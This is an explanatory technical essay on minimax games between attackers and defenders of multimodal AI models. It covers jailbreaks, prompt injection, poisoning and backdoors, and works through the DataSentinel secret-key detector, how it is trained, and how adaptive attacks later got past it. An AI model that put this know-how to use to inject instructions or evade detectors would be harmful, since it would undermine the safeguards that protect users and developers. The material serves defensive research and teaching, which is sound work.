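# Minimax Games Between Attackers and Defenders of Multimodal AI Models

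## Multimodal models, attacks on them, and minimax games

A multimodal AI model takes in or produces more than one kind of data, or modality, such as text, images and audio. A person can photograph a bus timetable and ask such a model when the last bus leaves, or play it a recording and ask for a translation. But an attacker can tamper with the input in any modality the model accepts, and researchers have written many papers on how people do this and how to stop them. The US standards institute NIST (2025) counted more than 11,000 papers on attacks against machine learning posted to a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024.

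Part of that literature treats the contest as a mathematical game, in which two players each make a choice and the outcome depends on both. The attacker tries to maximise some quantity, such as the share of attacks that succeed, and the defender tries to minimise it. The defender has to choose a defence knowing that the attacker will look for its weakest point, and so picks the one whose worst case is least bad. This is a minimax rule, because the defender minimises a maximum. *SoK* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2024) defines such a game for multimodal models and uses it to compare fifteen defences. Its title is short for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of survey common in computer security.

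### How a vision-language model works

Most attacks in the literature use visual inputs. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) tabulates 65 studies, of which 58 involve images or video and only 9 involve audio. The usual target is a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), an introductory textbook, divides such a model into a visual encoder, a language model, and a mechanism that joins them.

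A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers, also called an embedding) and predicts the next token from the vectors of the tokens so far. A visual encoder turns an image into a sequence of vectors that the language model can process too. The encoder cuts the image into small square patches, makes a vector from each patch, and then mixes information between patches, so that the vector for a patch of brown fur also reflects the dog around it. The resulting vectors are called visual tokens. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) used a typical set-up for training, in which an image of 224 × 224 pixels in patches of 14 × 14 gives 16 × 16 = 256 visual tokens. Doubling the image's width and height gives 1,024.

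Nothing so far makes the vector for a picture of a dog resemble the vector for the word "dog". The best-known way to bring this about is CLIP, the method of Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They collected 400 million images with their captions from the internet and trained an image encoder and a text encoder side by side. Each encoder ends in a projection into the same vector space, the shared embedding space. Training proceeds in batches of $N$ image-caption pairs. Let $u_i$ be the vector of image $i$ and $v_j$ the vector of caption $j$, both scaled to length one, so that the product $u_i \cdot v_j$ is near 1 when they point the same way. The loss for image $i$ is

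$$-\log \frac{\exp(u_i \cdot v_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(u_i \cdot v_j/\tau)},$$

where $\tau$ is a scale factor that training adjusts as well. The loss is small when image $i$ lies much closer to its own caption than to the other $N-1$ captions in the batch. A matching term does the same for each caption against all the images. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image had one right caption among 32,768. After enough of this, a photograph of a dog and the phrase "a photo of a dog" lie near each other, and one can classify a picture simply by checking which of several phrases lies closest.

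CLIP compares images with text but does not write. To get a model that answers questions about a picture, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, connected a CLIP image encoder to an existing language model with a single matrix, the projector. If $Z$ stands for the features that the encoder computes from the image, the projector computes

$$H = W Z,$$

and the columns of $H$ have the same length as the language model's word vectors. The visual tokens then sit in the input sequence alongside the tokens of the user's question. Liu and colleagues first trained only $W$, on about 595,000 image-caption pairs, leaving the encoder and the language model as they were. Then they trained $W$ and the language model together on conversations about images. The encoder never changed.

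Not all newer models are built this way. *Architecture-Dependent Fusion Pathways in MLLMs* (2026) distinguishes models that attach a projector to a finished language model from "native" ones that learn vision and language in one framework. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), most sizes of Gemma 4 have a conventional vision encoder of 150 or 550 million parameters, but the 12-billion-parameter version has none. Instead, one large matrix maps raw 48 × 48 pixel patches directly into the language model's embedding space, and another projection takes in sound in 40-millisecond slices.

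Brown and colleagues compared such designs using the same data and computing budget. An encoder trained from scratch did as well as a pretrained one, while models without any encoder did worse on questions about images, even when the team added as many parameters as the encoder would have had. A separately pretrained encoder is therefore optional, but most models still use one. Jain and colleagues point out that a pretrained encoder brings its old weaknesses into the new model. An attacker can also study a public encoder even if the language model behind it is secret.

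For the purposes of attack and defence, most of these designs fit one outline, which Jain and colleagues write in three steps. An encoder $E_i$ turns each input $X_i$ into features $Z_i$, a fusion step combines the features, and a decoder $g$ produces the output:

$$Z_i = E_i(X_i), \qquad Z_{\text{joint}} = f_{\text{fuse}}(Z_1, \dots, Z_n), \qquad Y = g(Z_{\text{joint}}).$$

An error that enters through one encoder passes through the fusion step into everything that follows. The user's typed question may be entirely innocent.

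### Five kinds of attack

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input that makes the model err, usually under a limit on size. In the standard formulation, which Jain and colleagues follow, the attacker adds $\delta_i$ to modality $i$ and solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(F(X+\delta),\, Y_{\text{true}}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta_i\|_p \le \epsilon_i \text{ for every } i.$$

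Here $F$ is the whole model, $L$ measures how far its output is from the correct one, and $\epsilon_i$ is the budget for modality $i$. With $p = \infty$, no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. Pixel values range from 0 to 255, so a budget of 16 allows a change of about 6% of the range, and a budget of 255 imposes no limit. A standard example, which NIST repeats, is a stop sign that a vision system misclassifies as a speed-limit sign, although any driver would still see a stop sign. Text is harder to alter subtly because letters can't be changed by small amounts. An attacker has to replace whole characters or words and try to keep the meaning.

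A jailbreak gets a model to produce output that its developer trained it to refuse. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a photograph of a hotel contains lettering that people do not notice, and the model returns hate speech when asked to describe the picture. Jain and colleagues observe that safety training is commonly strongest for text, so attackers can use images and audio to get around it.

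Prompt injection plants instructions in material that the model processes, such as a web page, an e-mail or a picture, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of the user's or the developer's. Jain and colleagues describe experiments in which a manipulated image caused an assistant to operate a tool, such as the user's calendar, without the user asking it to. The attack succeeds when the model follows the attacker's instructions, even if the output is inoffensive and looks normal.

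Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker inserts or alters training examples so that the model learns something false. If enough pictures of dogs have the caption "cat", the model will learn to call dogs cats. Sun and colleagues used this substitution in their tests.

A backdoor is a hidden rule, usually planted by poisoning, that stays inactive until a trigger appears. For example, a captioning model might describe photographs correctly but add a sentence of the attacker's choosing whenever a certain small mark appears in the corner. Ordinary testing will probably miss this because the test pictures do not carry the mark. NIST notes that a backdoor attack of this kind needs access to both the training data and the input that carries the trigger.

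The boundaries between these types of attack are not firm. *Survey of Adversarial Robustness in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) discusses prompt injection under jailbreaks, whereas Jain and colleagues treat it as a separate family. One type of attack can also be used to carry out another, as when an attacker perturbs an image to jailbreak a model.

### What the attacker knows

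A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture and parameters, so they can compute gradients, which show how the loss would change with each pixel, and use them to change the image in ways that increase the loss. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and look at outputs. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge of the model and might, for instance, know the vision encoder but not the language model.

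An attacker can still succeed without access to the model's internals. Such a black-box attacker can estimate a useful direction from repeated queries, and NIST reports that recent methods often need fewer than 1,000 of them. The attacker can also build the attack on a substitute model, and these attacks often carry over to the target. In the table by Jain and colleagues, 36 of 65 studies assume black-box access and 16 assume white-box access. White-box tests, which give the attacker access to the internals, remain useful because they show how severe an attack can be.

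A static attack is fixed in advance, without regard to the defence in place, while an adaptive attack is designed against that particular defence. NIST includes adaptive attacks in its broad definition of white-box attacks, but it helps to distinguish the two, because a tester may have every parameter of a model and still ignore the filter in front of it. Such a test provides little evidence about how well the filter works. NIST describes a history of defences that looked good against weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones, and recommends testing new defences against strong adaptive attacks.

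### A game with two filters

Suppose a defender has the resources to screen either the images or the text that reach a model, but not both. The attacker can attack through the image or the text. The invented numbers below give the attack success rate for each combination.

| | Image attack | Text attack | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter images | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Filter text | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

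This is a two-player zero-sum game, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses. A single number per cell, the payoff $P(d,a)$ for defence $d$ and attack $a$, therefore describes both players' interests. Choosing one row or column with certainty is a pure strategy.

Say the defender commits first and the attacker sees the choice. If the defender filters images, the attacker uses text and succeeds with probability 0.8. If the defender filters text, the attacker uses the image and succeeds with probability 0.9. The best pure defence is to filter images, and it guarantees that the attacker gets no more than 0.8. Now reverse the order, so that the attacker has to commit first. The defender answers an image attack by filtering images, which leaves 0.1, and a text attack by filtering text, which leaves 0.2. The attacker's best pure choice yields only 0.2. In symbols,

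$$\max_a \min_d P(d,a) = 0.2 \;\le\; \min_d \max_a P(d,a) = 0.8.$$

The inequality holds in every game of this kind, whatever the numbers. For any defence $d$ and attack $a$,

$$\min_{d'} P(d',a) \;\le\; P(d,a) \;\le\; \max_{a'} P(d,a').$$

The left end does not depend on $d$, and the right end does not depend on $a$. So the left end at the attacker's best $a$ cannot exceed the right end at the defender's best $d$. This means a player never does worse by seeing the opponent's choice before making their own. Here that knowledge is worth 0.6. In practice, the defender usually has to commit first.

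Sometimes the two sides of the inequality are equal. Then there is a saddle point, a pair $(d^*, a^*)$ from which neither player gains by moving alone:

$$P(d^*,a) \le P(d^*,a^*) \le P(d,a^*) \quad \text{for all } a \text{ and } d.$$

With the numbers in the table, no pair of choices is stable. If the defender filters images, the attacker does better with text. The defender then does better by filtering text, the attacker switches to images, and the defender goes back to filtering images. A stable pair would exist if text attacks succeeded 0.85 of the time against the text filter. Filtering images would then be the better defense against either attack, and text would be the better attack on filtered images. Neither player would gain by switching, the attack would succeed 0.8 of the time, and the order of moves would not matter.

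The way out is to be unpredictable. A mixed strategy is a random choice among pure strategies with fixed probabilities. Let the defender filter images with probability $p$ and text otherwise. The expected success rates are then

$$\text{image attack: } 0.1p + 0.9(1-p) = 0.9 - 0.8p, \qquad \text{text attack: } 0.8p + 0.2(1-p) = 0.2 + 0.6p.$$

Raising $p$ makes image attacks less effective and text attacks more effective. The attacker will use whichever is more effective, so the defender should choose $p$ to make them equal: $0.9 - 0.8p = 0.2 + 0.6p$, which gives $p = 1/2$. Choosing between the same two filters with a fair coin toss holds either attack to 0.5, compared with 0.8 for the best pure defence.

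The defender cannot reduce the attacker's probability of success below 0.5, because an attacker who uses the image with probability 3/7 and the text with probability 4/7 succeeds half the time against either filter. This strategy and the defender's mixed strategy form a saddle point, and 0.5 is the value of the game.

The attacker may know that the defender tosses a fair coin, but the strategy works only if the attacker can't see the result before choosing an attack. An attacker who could find out which filter was running would succeed at a rate of 0.8 half the time and 0.9 the other half, or 0.85 on average. That is worse for the defender than filtering images every day, even if the attacker knows about it.

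### What the minimax model assumes about the attacker

Sun and colleagues explicitly assume that both players have full knowledge of the environment, that each can see all of the other's strategies, and that the opponent is fully rational. In the two-filter game, this means that the attacker knows the table and the defender's strategy, and always picks the most damaging reply. The zero-sum form also assumes that the attacker's gain equals the defender's loss, and that no attack takes more resources to mount than another.

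Real attackers often fall short of the best attacker that a minimax game assumes. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images, without solving any optimisation problem. A minimax figure is deliberately pessimistic against such attackers, since a defence that holds the best attacker to 0.5 holds a less skilled one to 0.5 or less.

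The assumption about the set of strategies is more troublesome, because when it fails, attacks can succeed more often than the guarantee allows. A minimax guarantee covers only the attacks in the table, and Sun and colleagues concede that defenders rarely know everything an attacker might do. Suppose the table leaves out a third attack, which splits its content between image and text and succeeds 0.7 of the time whichever filter is running. The coin toss's worst case, calculated from the table, would still be 0.5, but the true worst case would be 0.7.

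Average-case testing asks a different question. The tester collects a sample of attacks, runs the defence on all of them and reports the mean. Suppose that 80% of the attacks in the sample come through text and 20% through images. Filtering text then lets through $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.34$ of them, and filtering images lets through $0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.66$. The average clearly favours the text filter. It is also the defence with the worse worst case, and once attackers notice it and turn to images they succeed 0.9 of the time. A minimax test would have scored the text filter at 0.9 from the start. (Adversarial training applies the same principle while a model is still learning, by training it on attacks recomputed against its current state.)

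If attackers kept using text 80% of the time, a cautious defender who tossed a coin would face an attack success rate of 0.5, compared with 0.34 for the text filter alone. Blurred photographs and bad microphones do not change in response to a defence, so for them the average over realistic inputs is the better guide. The case for minimax depends on the attacker's ability to change course after seeing the defence.

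## How the game is written for detectors, input cleaning and hardened models

A game between two filters and two attacks fits in a small table. With a real model, the choices are programs, and there are too many to list. Sun and colleagues therefore write the game with sets in their survey (first posted in November 2024; sixth version, February 2026). The attacker picks a method $a$ from a set $A$ of attacks, the defender picks $d$ from a set $D$ of defences, and loss functions replace the numbers in the table.

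In the first version of the game, the defender uses a detector, which sorts inputs into clean and attacked. Adapted versions cover defences that clean every input before the model receives it and defences that harden the model itself.

### The detection game

The attacker starts from an ordinary input $x_a$, say a photograph with a question, and turns it into

$$x'_a = a(x_a, n, s).$$

The letters $n$ and $s$ stand for noise and signal, terms from communication theory. An attacker can add noise or tamper with the meaningful content, in one modality or in several. The formula does not explicitly limit the size of the change, so any limit has to be built into the set $A$. Without a limit, the attacker could replace the whole photograph with another.

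The altered input goes both to the detector $d$ and to the multimodal model $m$. The attacker hopes that $d$ will call it clean and that $m$ will give a particular wrong answer, the target $y_a$. Sun and colleagues measure both with a loss $\ell$, for which they suggest cross-entropy. If a system gives probability $p$ to some answer, its cross-entropy loss on that answer is $-\ln p$. This is 0 when $p = 1$ and 0.69 when $p = 0.5$, and it grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0. With $y_c$ for the label "clean", the attacker solves

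$$\max_{a \in A}\; \big[-\ell(y_c, d(x'_a)) - \alpha\, \ell(y_a, m(x'_a))\big].$$

The minus signs turn small losses into large payoffs. The evasion term, on the left, is highest when the detector classifies the input as clean with high confidence. The misleading term, on the right, is highest when the model predicts the attacker's target with high confidence, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of this term.

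A detector that flags everything misses no attack and is useless, so the defender's objective has to charge for false alarms as well. Let $X_a$ be the inputs that the attacker alters and $X_c$ a set of harmless ones. The combined game is

$$\min_{d \in D} \Big[ \frac{1}{|X_a|} \sum_{x_a \in X_a} \max_{a \in A} \big(-\ell(y_c, d(x'_a)) - \alpha\, \ell(y_a, m(x'_a))\big) + \frac{\beta}{|X_c|} \sum_{x_c \in X_c} \ell(y_c, d(x_c)) \Big].$$

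For a given detector, the attacker finds the most rewarding attack on each input in $X_a$, and the sum averages the results. The false-alarm term adds $\beta$ times the detector's loss on harmless inputs. The defender chooses the detector that minimizes the total.

Because the maximum is inside the average, the attacker can use a different method for each input. If one method works only on photographs and another only on screenshots, this attacker succeeds on both. The false-alarm term does not contain $a$, so no attack can change it.

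### What alpha and beta do

Suppose the attacker has two methods. The detector judges attack 1 clean with probability 0.9, and the model gives the attacker's target with probability 0.5. For attack 2 the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.95. With $\alpha = 1$ the payoffs are

$$\ln 0.9 + \ln 0.5 = -0.80, \qquad \ln 0.5 + \ln 0.95 = -0.74,$$

and the attacker prefers attack 2. With $\alpha = 0.5$ they become

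$$\ln 0.9 + 0.5 \ln 0.5 = -0.45, \qquad \ln 0.5 + 0.5 \ln 0.95 = -0.72,$$

and the attacker prefers attack 1. The preference changes at $\alpha = \ln 1.8 / \ln 1.9$, or about 0.92.

The natural setting is arguably $\alpha = 1$. If the detector passes the input with probability $p$ and the model gives the target with probability $q$, the payoff is $\ln p + \alpha \ln q = \ln(p\,q^{\alpha})$. At $\alpha = 1$ this is the logarithm of $pq$, which is the probability that both happen if the two events are independent. Under that assumption, attack 1 succeeds 45% of the time and attack 2 succeeds 47.5%. A defender who set $\alpha$ to 0.5 would spend effort on attack 1, although attack 2 succeeds slightly more often.

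To see the effect of $\beta$, let the defender choose between the detector just described and a stricter one. The lenient detector judges harmless inputs clean with probability 0.99. The strict one does so with probability 0.8, but it passes attack 1 with probability only 0.6 and attack 2 with probability 0.3. Keeping $\alpha = 1$ gives these values:

| | Payoff of attack 1 | Payoff of attack 2 | Loss on harmless inputs |
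|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient detector | −0.80 | −0.74 | 0.01 |
| Strict detector | −1.20 | −1.26 | 0.22 |

The attacker uses attack 2 against the lenient detector and attack 1 against the strict one. At $\beta = 1$ the totals are −0.73 for the lenient detector and −0.98 for the strict one, so the defender, who wants the lower total, picks the strict detector. At $\beta = 5$ they are −0.69 and −0.09, so the lenient one is better. The defender is indifferent when $\beta$ is about 2.2. The value of $\beta$ has to be set by judging how much trouble a false alarm causes compared with a missed attack, which will differ between a hospital and a photo-sharing site.

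### Cleaning the input and hardening the model

A defence that cleans inputs makes no judgement about whether an attack is under way. It alters everything that arrives, for instance by compressing each image, and passes the result on to the model. The attacker has nothing to evade, so the evasion term disappears, and with it the need for $\alpha$:

$$\max_{a \in A}\; \big[-\ell(y_a, m(d(x'_a)))\big].$$

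The defence $d$ now modifies the input before it reaches the model. Unlike a detector, a cleaner can therefore change the model's answer to an attacked picture. The attacker has to find a change that still works after cleaning.

For a hardened model, Sun and colleagues write

$$\max_{a \in A}\; \big[-\ell(y_a, d(m(x'_a)))\big].$$

They describe $d(m(\cdot))$ as the enhanced model. Read literally, though, the formula applies $d$ to the model's output, as a filter on answers would. Retraining changes $m$ itself, which a notation such as $m_d(x'_a)$ would make clearer. The difference matters in practice because a filter can block a bad answer but may be unable to recover the right one.

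In both cases Sun and colleagues obtain the full game by putting the new attacker's objective inside the average and keeping the false-alarm term from the detection game, $\ell(y_c, d(x_c))$, unchanged. That term no longer fits. The output of a cleaner is an image or a text, and one cannot compare a cleaned photograph with the label "clean". For a hardened model, $d$ takes the model rather than the raw input. What the defender needs to know is whether the protected model still answers ordinary questions correctly. If $y$ is the right answer to the harmless input $x_c$, the cleaning game should probably read

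$$\min_{d \in D} \Big[ \frac{1}{|X_a|} \sum_{x_a \in X_a} \max_{a \in A} \big(-\ell(y_a, m(d(x'_a)))\big) + \frac{\beta}{|X_c|} \sum_{x_c \in X_c} \ell(y, m(d(x_c))) \Big],$$

and the game for hardening should have $m_d(x_c)$ in the last term. A cleaner that turned every picture into a grey square would defeat any attack on the image. Only the last term, in its corrected form, rules it out.

### DataSentinel and the secret key

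Sun and colleagues' detection game has the same form as the one in *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025), which deals with prompt injection in text. DataSentinel is a detector for applications that send a language model an instruction along with outside data, such as a request to summarise a web page and the text of that page. Sun and colleagues cite DataSentinel and include it among the defences they test.

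DataSentinel uses a second language model, separate from the one that performs the application's task. The application tells this detection model to repeat a secret key (a random seven-character string in the experiments) and ignore the text that follows, then appends the outside data. DataSentinel passes the data as clean if the key appears in the output. Otherwise it flags the data, because the detection model has presumably followed an instruction hidden there. In one of the paper's examples, the data is a line from a film review, and the detection model repeats the key. When the data also contains a request to classify another sentence, the model answers "negative" and omits the key.

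The test, called known-answer detection, is older. Earlier versions used an ordinary language model, which sometimes ignored the injected instruction and returned the key anyway, so the contaminated input went undetected. Liu and colleagues fine-tune the detection model to be more susceptible to injected instructions, so that it misses fewer contaminated inputs. They also tried the reverse, using two models that other researchers had trained to resist prompt injection. As detectors, these missed 99% and 95% of contaminated inputs in a test with adaptive attacks. When the same models did the application's work, they still carried out the injected task for 5% and 4% of the inputs they had missed.

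In symbols, let $g$ be the detection model, $s_d$ its instruction and $k$ the key. Let $f$ be the model that does the application's work, with instruction $s_t$ and genuine data $x_t$. Write $x'$ for contaminated data and $y_e$ for the answer the attacker is after. The sign $\|$ joins two texts. The game is

$$\min_{g} \Big[ \frac{1}{|D_t|\,|D_e|} \sum_{D_t,\, D_e} \max_{x'} \big(-\ell(k, g(s_d \| x')) - \alpha\, \ell(y_e, f(s_t \| x'))\big) + \frac{\beta}{|D_t|} \sum_{D_t} \ell(k, g(s_d \| x_t)) \Big],$$

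where the sums run over a set $D_t$ of genuine tasks and a set $D_e$ of injected ones. The key plays the part of the label "clean" in Sun and colleagues' version, and $y_e$ plays the part of the target answer.

The attacker's two aims conflict. The contaminated data must make $f$ follow the instruction it contains, but to evade detection it must also let $g$ repeat the key as if there were no instruction.

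The attacker in the formula knows everything, including the key, but Liu and colleagues call this attacker hypothetical. In their threat model, a real attacker may know the parameters of both language models and the wording of the detection instruction, but not the key, which the defender draws at random.

### Solving the game in alternating steps

Both teams regard an exact solution as impractical. Sun and colleagues run a prepared collection of attacks against a collection of defences and compare the results. Liu and colleagues recompute the attack as the detector learns. They begin with a pool of 500 short summarisation tasks and repeat three steps:

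1. Draw one task at random to serve as the injected task. The other 499 serve as genuine tasks.
2. Hold the detection model fixed and search for contaminated data that gets past it and still makes the working model perform the injected task.
3. Hold that data fixed and adjust the detection model for 500 small steps, so that it drops the key on contaminated data and repeats it on clean data.

This loop runs three times by default. Further rounds made little difference because both error rates were already close to zero. The fine-tuning took about three hours on one graphics processor, at a reported cost of $0.90.

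The misleading term does not directly affect step 3, because $g$ does not appear in it. It affects step 3 indirectly, because $\alpha$ influences which contaminated data the search in step 2 finds.

Step 2 takes the most computation because, in principle, the attacker should tailor the contaminated data to each of the 499 pairs of tasks. Liu and colleagues instead search for one piece of connecting text that all the pairs share, which reduces 499 searches to one. The search is also approximate, because text consists of separate tokens and can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. It replaces tokens one at a time, using gradients to pick promising replacements.

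The shortcut weakens the simulated attacker. Let $L_i$ be the attacker's payoff on pair $i$ of $n$ pairs. Then

$$\max_{z} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(z) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{x'} L_i(x'),$$

because one shared text $z$ can do no better on any pair than the best contaminated data for that pair. The training loss therefore understates the worst case, even before one allows for the imperfect search. Liu and colleagues concede that their constraint may make the attack weaker. They rely on tests to show that the resulting detector also copes with attackers who are free to alter all of the data.

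### The error rates DataSentinel achieved

The tests used seven text tasks, including spam detection, grammar correction and summarisation. Each served as both the genuine task and the injected one, giving 49 combinations. Nine existing attacks produced 35,700 contaminated inputs. DataSentinel wrongly flagged 1% of the clean inputs for one task and none for the other six. It missed at most 7% of the contaminated inputs in any combination, and usually none.

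Known-answer detection without fine-tuning wrongly flagged 1% to 10% of clean inputs, and it missed up to 21% of contaminated inputs against the strongest of the existing attacks. PromptGuard, a detector from Meta, missed none of those attacks but flagged at least 60% of clean inputs on every task and all of them on two tasks.

Minimax training was evidently not enough without the secret key. When Liu and colleagues used the same alternating training on an ordinary classifier, which labeled each input as contaminated or clean, the classifier wrongly flagged between 30% and 72% of clean inputs and still missed between 13% and 57% of attacks.

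They then tested a variant that kept the key but was trained without the game, on a fixed, simple attack and for twice as many steps as the full version. The table gives the share of contaminated inputs that each detector missed when the attacker had optimised the text against that detector. The injected task was always sentiment analysis, which means judging whether a text is positive or negative.

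| Detector | Genuine task is of another kind | Genuine task is also sentiment analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Known-answer detection, no fine-tuning | 18–53% | 93% |
| Fine-tuned on a fixed attack | 16–43% | 96% |
| DataSentinel | 0–6% | 87% |

The first column of results is good evidence for recomputing the attack during training. Fine-tuning on a fixed attack hardly helped against an attacker who adapted, and on one of the six tasks it more than doubled the misses.

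The 87% arises because the secret-key test detects only instructions. If an application already judges sentiment, an attacker who wants a false verdict can alter the data, as in an ordinary adversarial perturbation, without injecting an instruction. The test can also produce false positives. Liu and colleagues note that users sometimes put legitimate instructions in their data, and DataSentinel may flag those.

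The choice of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ made little difference over a wide range, and Liu and colleagues recommend setting both to 1. They report that a very small $\beta$ leads to many missed attacks and a very large one to many false alarms, although one would expect the reverse because $\beta$ multiplies the penalty for false alarms. When $\alpha$ is very large, the simulated attacker hardly tries to evade detection, so the detector learns too little.

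DataSentinel's low error rates have not held up against stronger attackers or attackers with different aims. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) examined DataSentinel and other defences and reports adaptive attacks that got past every detector. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) tested the released DataSentinel detector on attempts to extract an application's hidden instructions, and it caught only 38.3% of them. In the original tests, it had caught every example of one such attack. The newer attempts often just ask for the hidden text, with no obvious attempt to take over the model. DataSentinel learned from attacks that inject a rival task, so the game it was trained on mostly did not cover these requests.

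DataSentinel handles only text, and Liu and colleagues leave multimodal models to future work. Tests of *VLMShield* (2026), a detector of malicious prompts to vision-language models, use a similar attacker for images and text together. That attacker minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\,\big(L^{\text{text}}_{\text{adv}} + L^{\text{image}}_{\text{adv}}\big) + \lambda\, L_{\text{evade}},$$

where each modality has its own loss for misleading the model and one loss covers evasion by the combined input. Dividing by $\lambda$ shows that $(1-\lambda)/\lambda$ does the work of $\alpha$. A $\lambda$ of one half corresponds to $\alpha = 1$, and a $\lambda$ of two thirds to $\alpha = 0.5$.

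### Problems in the detection formula

Sun and colleagues' explanation of the misleading term contradicts its sign in their formulas. They say the term encourages errors by *increasing* the model's loss on the attack target, but the attacker maximises $-\alpha\,\ell(y_a, m(x'_a))$, which means making that loss small. In the example above, attack 2 brings the model to the target with probability 0.95, a loss of 0.05, and attack 1 does so with probability 0.5, a loss of 0.69. An attacker who followed the explanation would prefer attack 1, which works less well. The explanation seems to confuse two kinds of attack. An attacker who wants any error raises the loss on the right answer, but the formulas describe one who wants a particular error and so lowers the loss on that answer. Sun and colleagues repeat the explanation for cleaning and for hardening.

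The two players' separate objectives are also not exact opposites, as a zero-sum game requires them to be. Before combining them, Sun and colleagues give the defender an objective with the same false-alarm term as the combined game, but for attacked inputs the defender minimises the average of $\ell(y_a, d(x'_a))$. Here $y_a$ has to mean the label "attacked", although in the attacker's objective it means the wrong answer that the model should give. If $p$ is the probability that the detector calls an attacked input clean, this defender minimises $-\ln(1-p)$, while the attacker's evasion term is $\ln p$. Both rise with $p$, so the players want opposite things on any single input. But the two terms are on different scales, so their averages over several inputs can rank the same outcomes differently.

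Suppose an even detector gives two attacked inputs a probability of 0.5 each of being clean, and an uneven one gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Each misses half the attacks on average. The defender's separate objective is 0.69 for the even detector and 1.20 for the uneven one, and it favours the even detector because lower is better. In the combined game, the evasion terms average −0.69 for the even detector and −1.20 for the uneven one, so the uneven detector now has the better value. If nothing else differs between the two, the defender's choice depends on which formula it uses.

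The combined formula on its own is a proper zero-sum game, since both players optimise the same expression. The separate objectives in DataSentinel also agree, because the attacker maximises $-\ell(k, g(s_d\|x'))$ and the defender minimises it. The mismatch appears only in Sun and colleagues' separate objective for the defender, which uses a second label for attacked inputs.

Another difficulty in both papers is that the defender's objective has no lower limit, because $\ln p$ falls towards minus infinity as $p$ approaches 0. The attacker's payoff, by contrast, cannot exceed zero, which it reaches when evasion and misleading are both certain. If a detector already passes an attacked input with a probability of only one in a thousand, reducing this to one in a million improves the objective by 6.9 but makes almost no practical difference. If the same change cut the probability of accepting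 a harmless input from 0.9 to 0.1, the false-alarm term would rise by only 2.2 at $\beta = 1$, so the formula would favour the changed detector even though it had become nearly unusable.

The same term concentrates training on attacks the detector already catches. Suppose the detector computes a score $u$ and uses the logistic function to turn it into a probability that the input is clean, $p = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. The slope of $\ln p$ with respect to $u$ is $1-p$. This slope is only 0.1 for an attack that slips through with $p = 0.9$, but 0.99 for one that the detector has practically caught, with $p = 0.01$. With $-\ln(1-p)$ the slope is $p$, so the missed attack has the larger effect on training.

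DataSentinel's low false positive rate suggests that these problems do not make it unusable. Its training takes a limited number of small steps and stops long before the objective can diverge to minus infinity. However, the result then depends partly on when training stops, so it is not simply the solution of the stated game. Using the attack success rate as the payoff would remove the problem in theory, because the rate always lies between 0 and 1. But it is harder to optimise, because a small change to a detector often leaves the number of successful attacks unchanged.

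### Systems with several layers

A deployed model usually sits inside a larger system, with filters before and after it and limits on what it may do. Sun and colleagues extend the game to a system of $k$ layers with the recursion

$$L_k = \ell_k \oplus (L_{k-1} \mid b_{k-1}).$$

$L_k$ is the loss of the whole system up to layer $k$, and $\ell_k$ is the loss of the model at that layer, taken from the combined game. The constraint $b_{k-1}$ restricts what passes from one layer to the next, for instance by controlling access or limiting the amount of data. The paper calls the operator $\oplus$ a constrained composition and does not define it further.

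Nobody can calculate $L_k$ without a definition. Suppose a system has two layers and each loss is the probability that an attack defeats that layer, 0.3 for one and 0.2 for the other, with independent failures. If the attacker must defeat both layers, the system fails with probability $0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.06$. If defeating either is enough, it fails with probability $1 - 0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.44$. Both arrangements exist in practice. An attacker has to get past a filter placed after a model as well as the model itself, but a second program that reads the same untrusted web page gives the attacker another way in.

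Sun and colleagues treat their experimental results for individual models as a lower bound on how well a complete system would be defended. That is reasonable if each added layer only makes attacks harder, but a layer that also gives the attacker a new opening can make the complete system easier to attack than the model alone.

They also suggest running several complementary detectors when the defender does not know all of $A$, and describe such an ensemble as an approximation to a mixed strategy. But a mixed strategy works only while the attacker cannot tell which defence is running, and detectors that all run at once form a single fixed defence that an adaptive attacker can prepare for. False alarms also add up. If two detectors each independently flag 5% of harmless inputs, a system that blocks anything either one flags will block almost 10% of them.

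## Training multimodal models against worst-case inputs

Liu and colleagues recomputed their attack on DataSentinel three times while the detector learned. Adversarial training hardens a whole model by the same kind of alternation, but usually recomputes the attack for every batch of training examples. Madry and colleagues gave the method its standard form in 2017, for image classifiers. Let $f_\theta$ be a model with parameters $\theta$, and let $x$ be an input from the training data $D$ whose right answer is $y$. The defender solves

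$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

In the inner maximisation, the attacker searches for the perturbation $\delta$ that does the most damage within the budget $\epsilon$. In the outer minimisation, the defender searches for parameters that keep this damage small on average. The maximum is inside the average, as in Sun and colleagues' games, so the attacker can fit the perturbation to each input.

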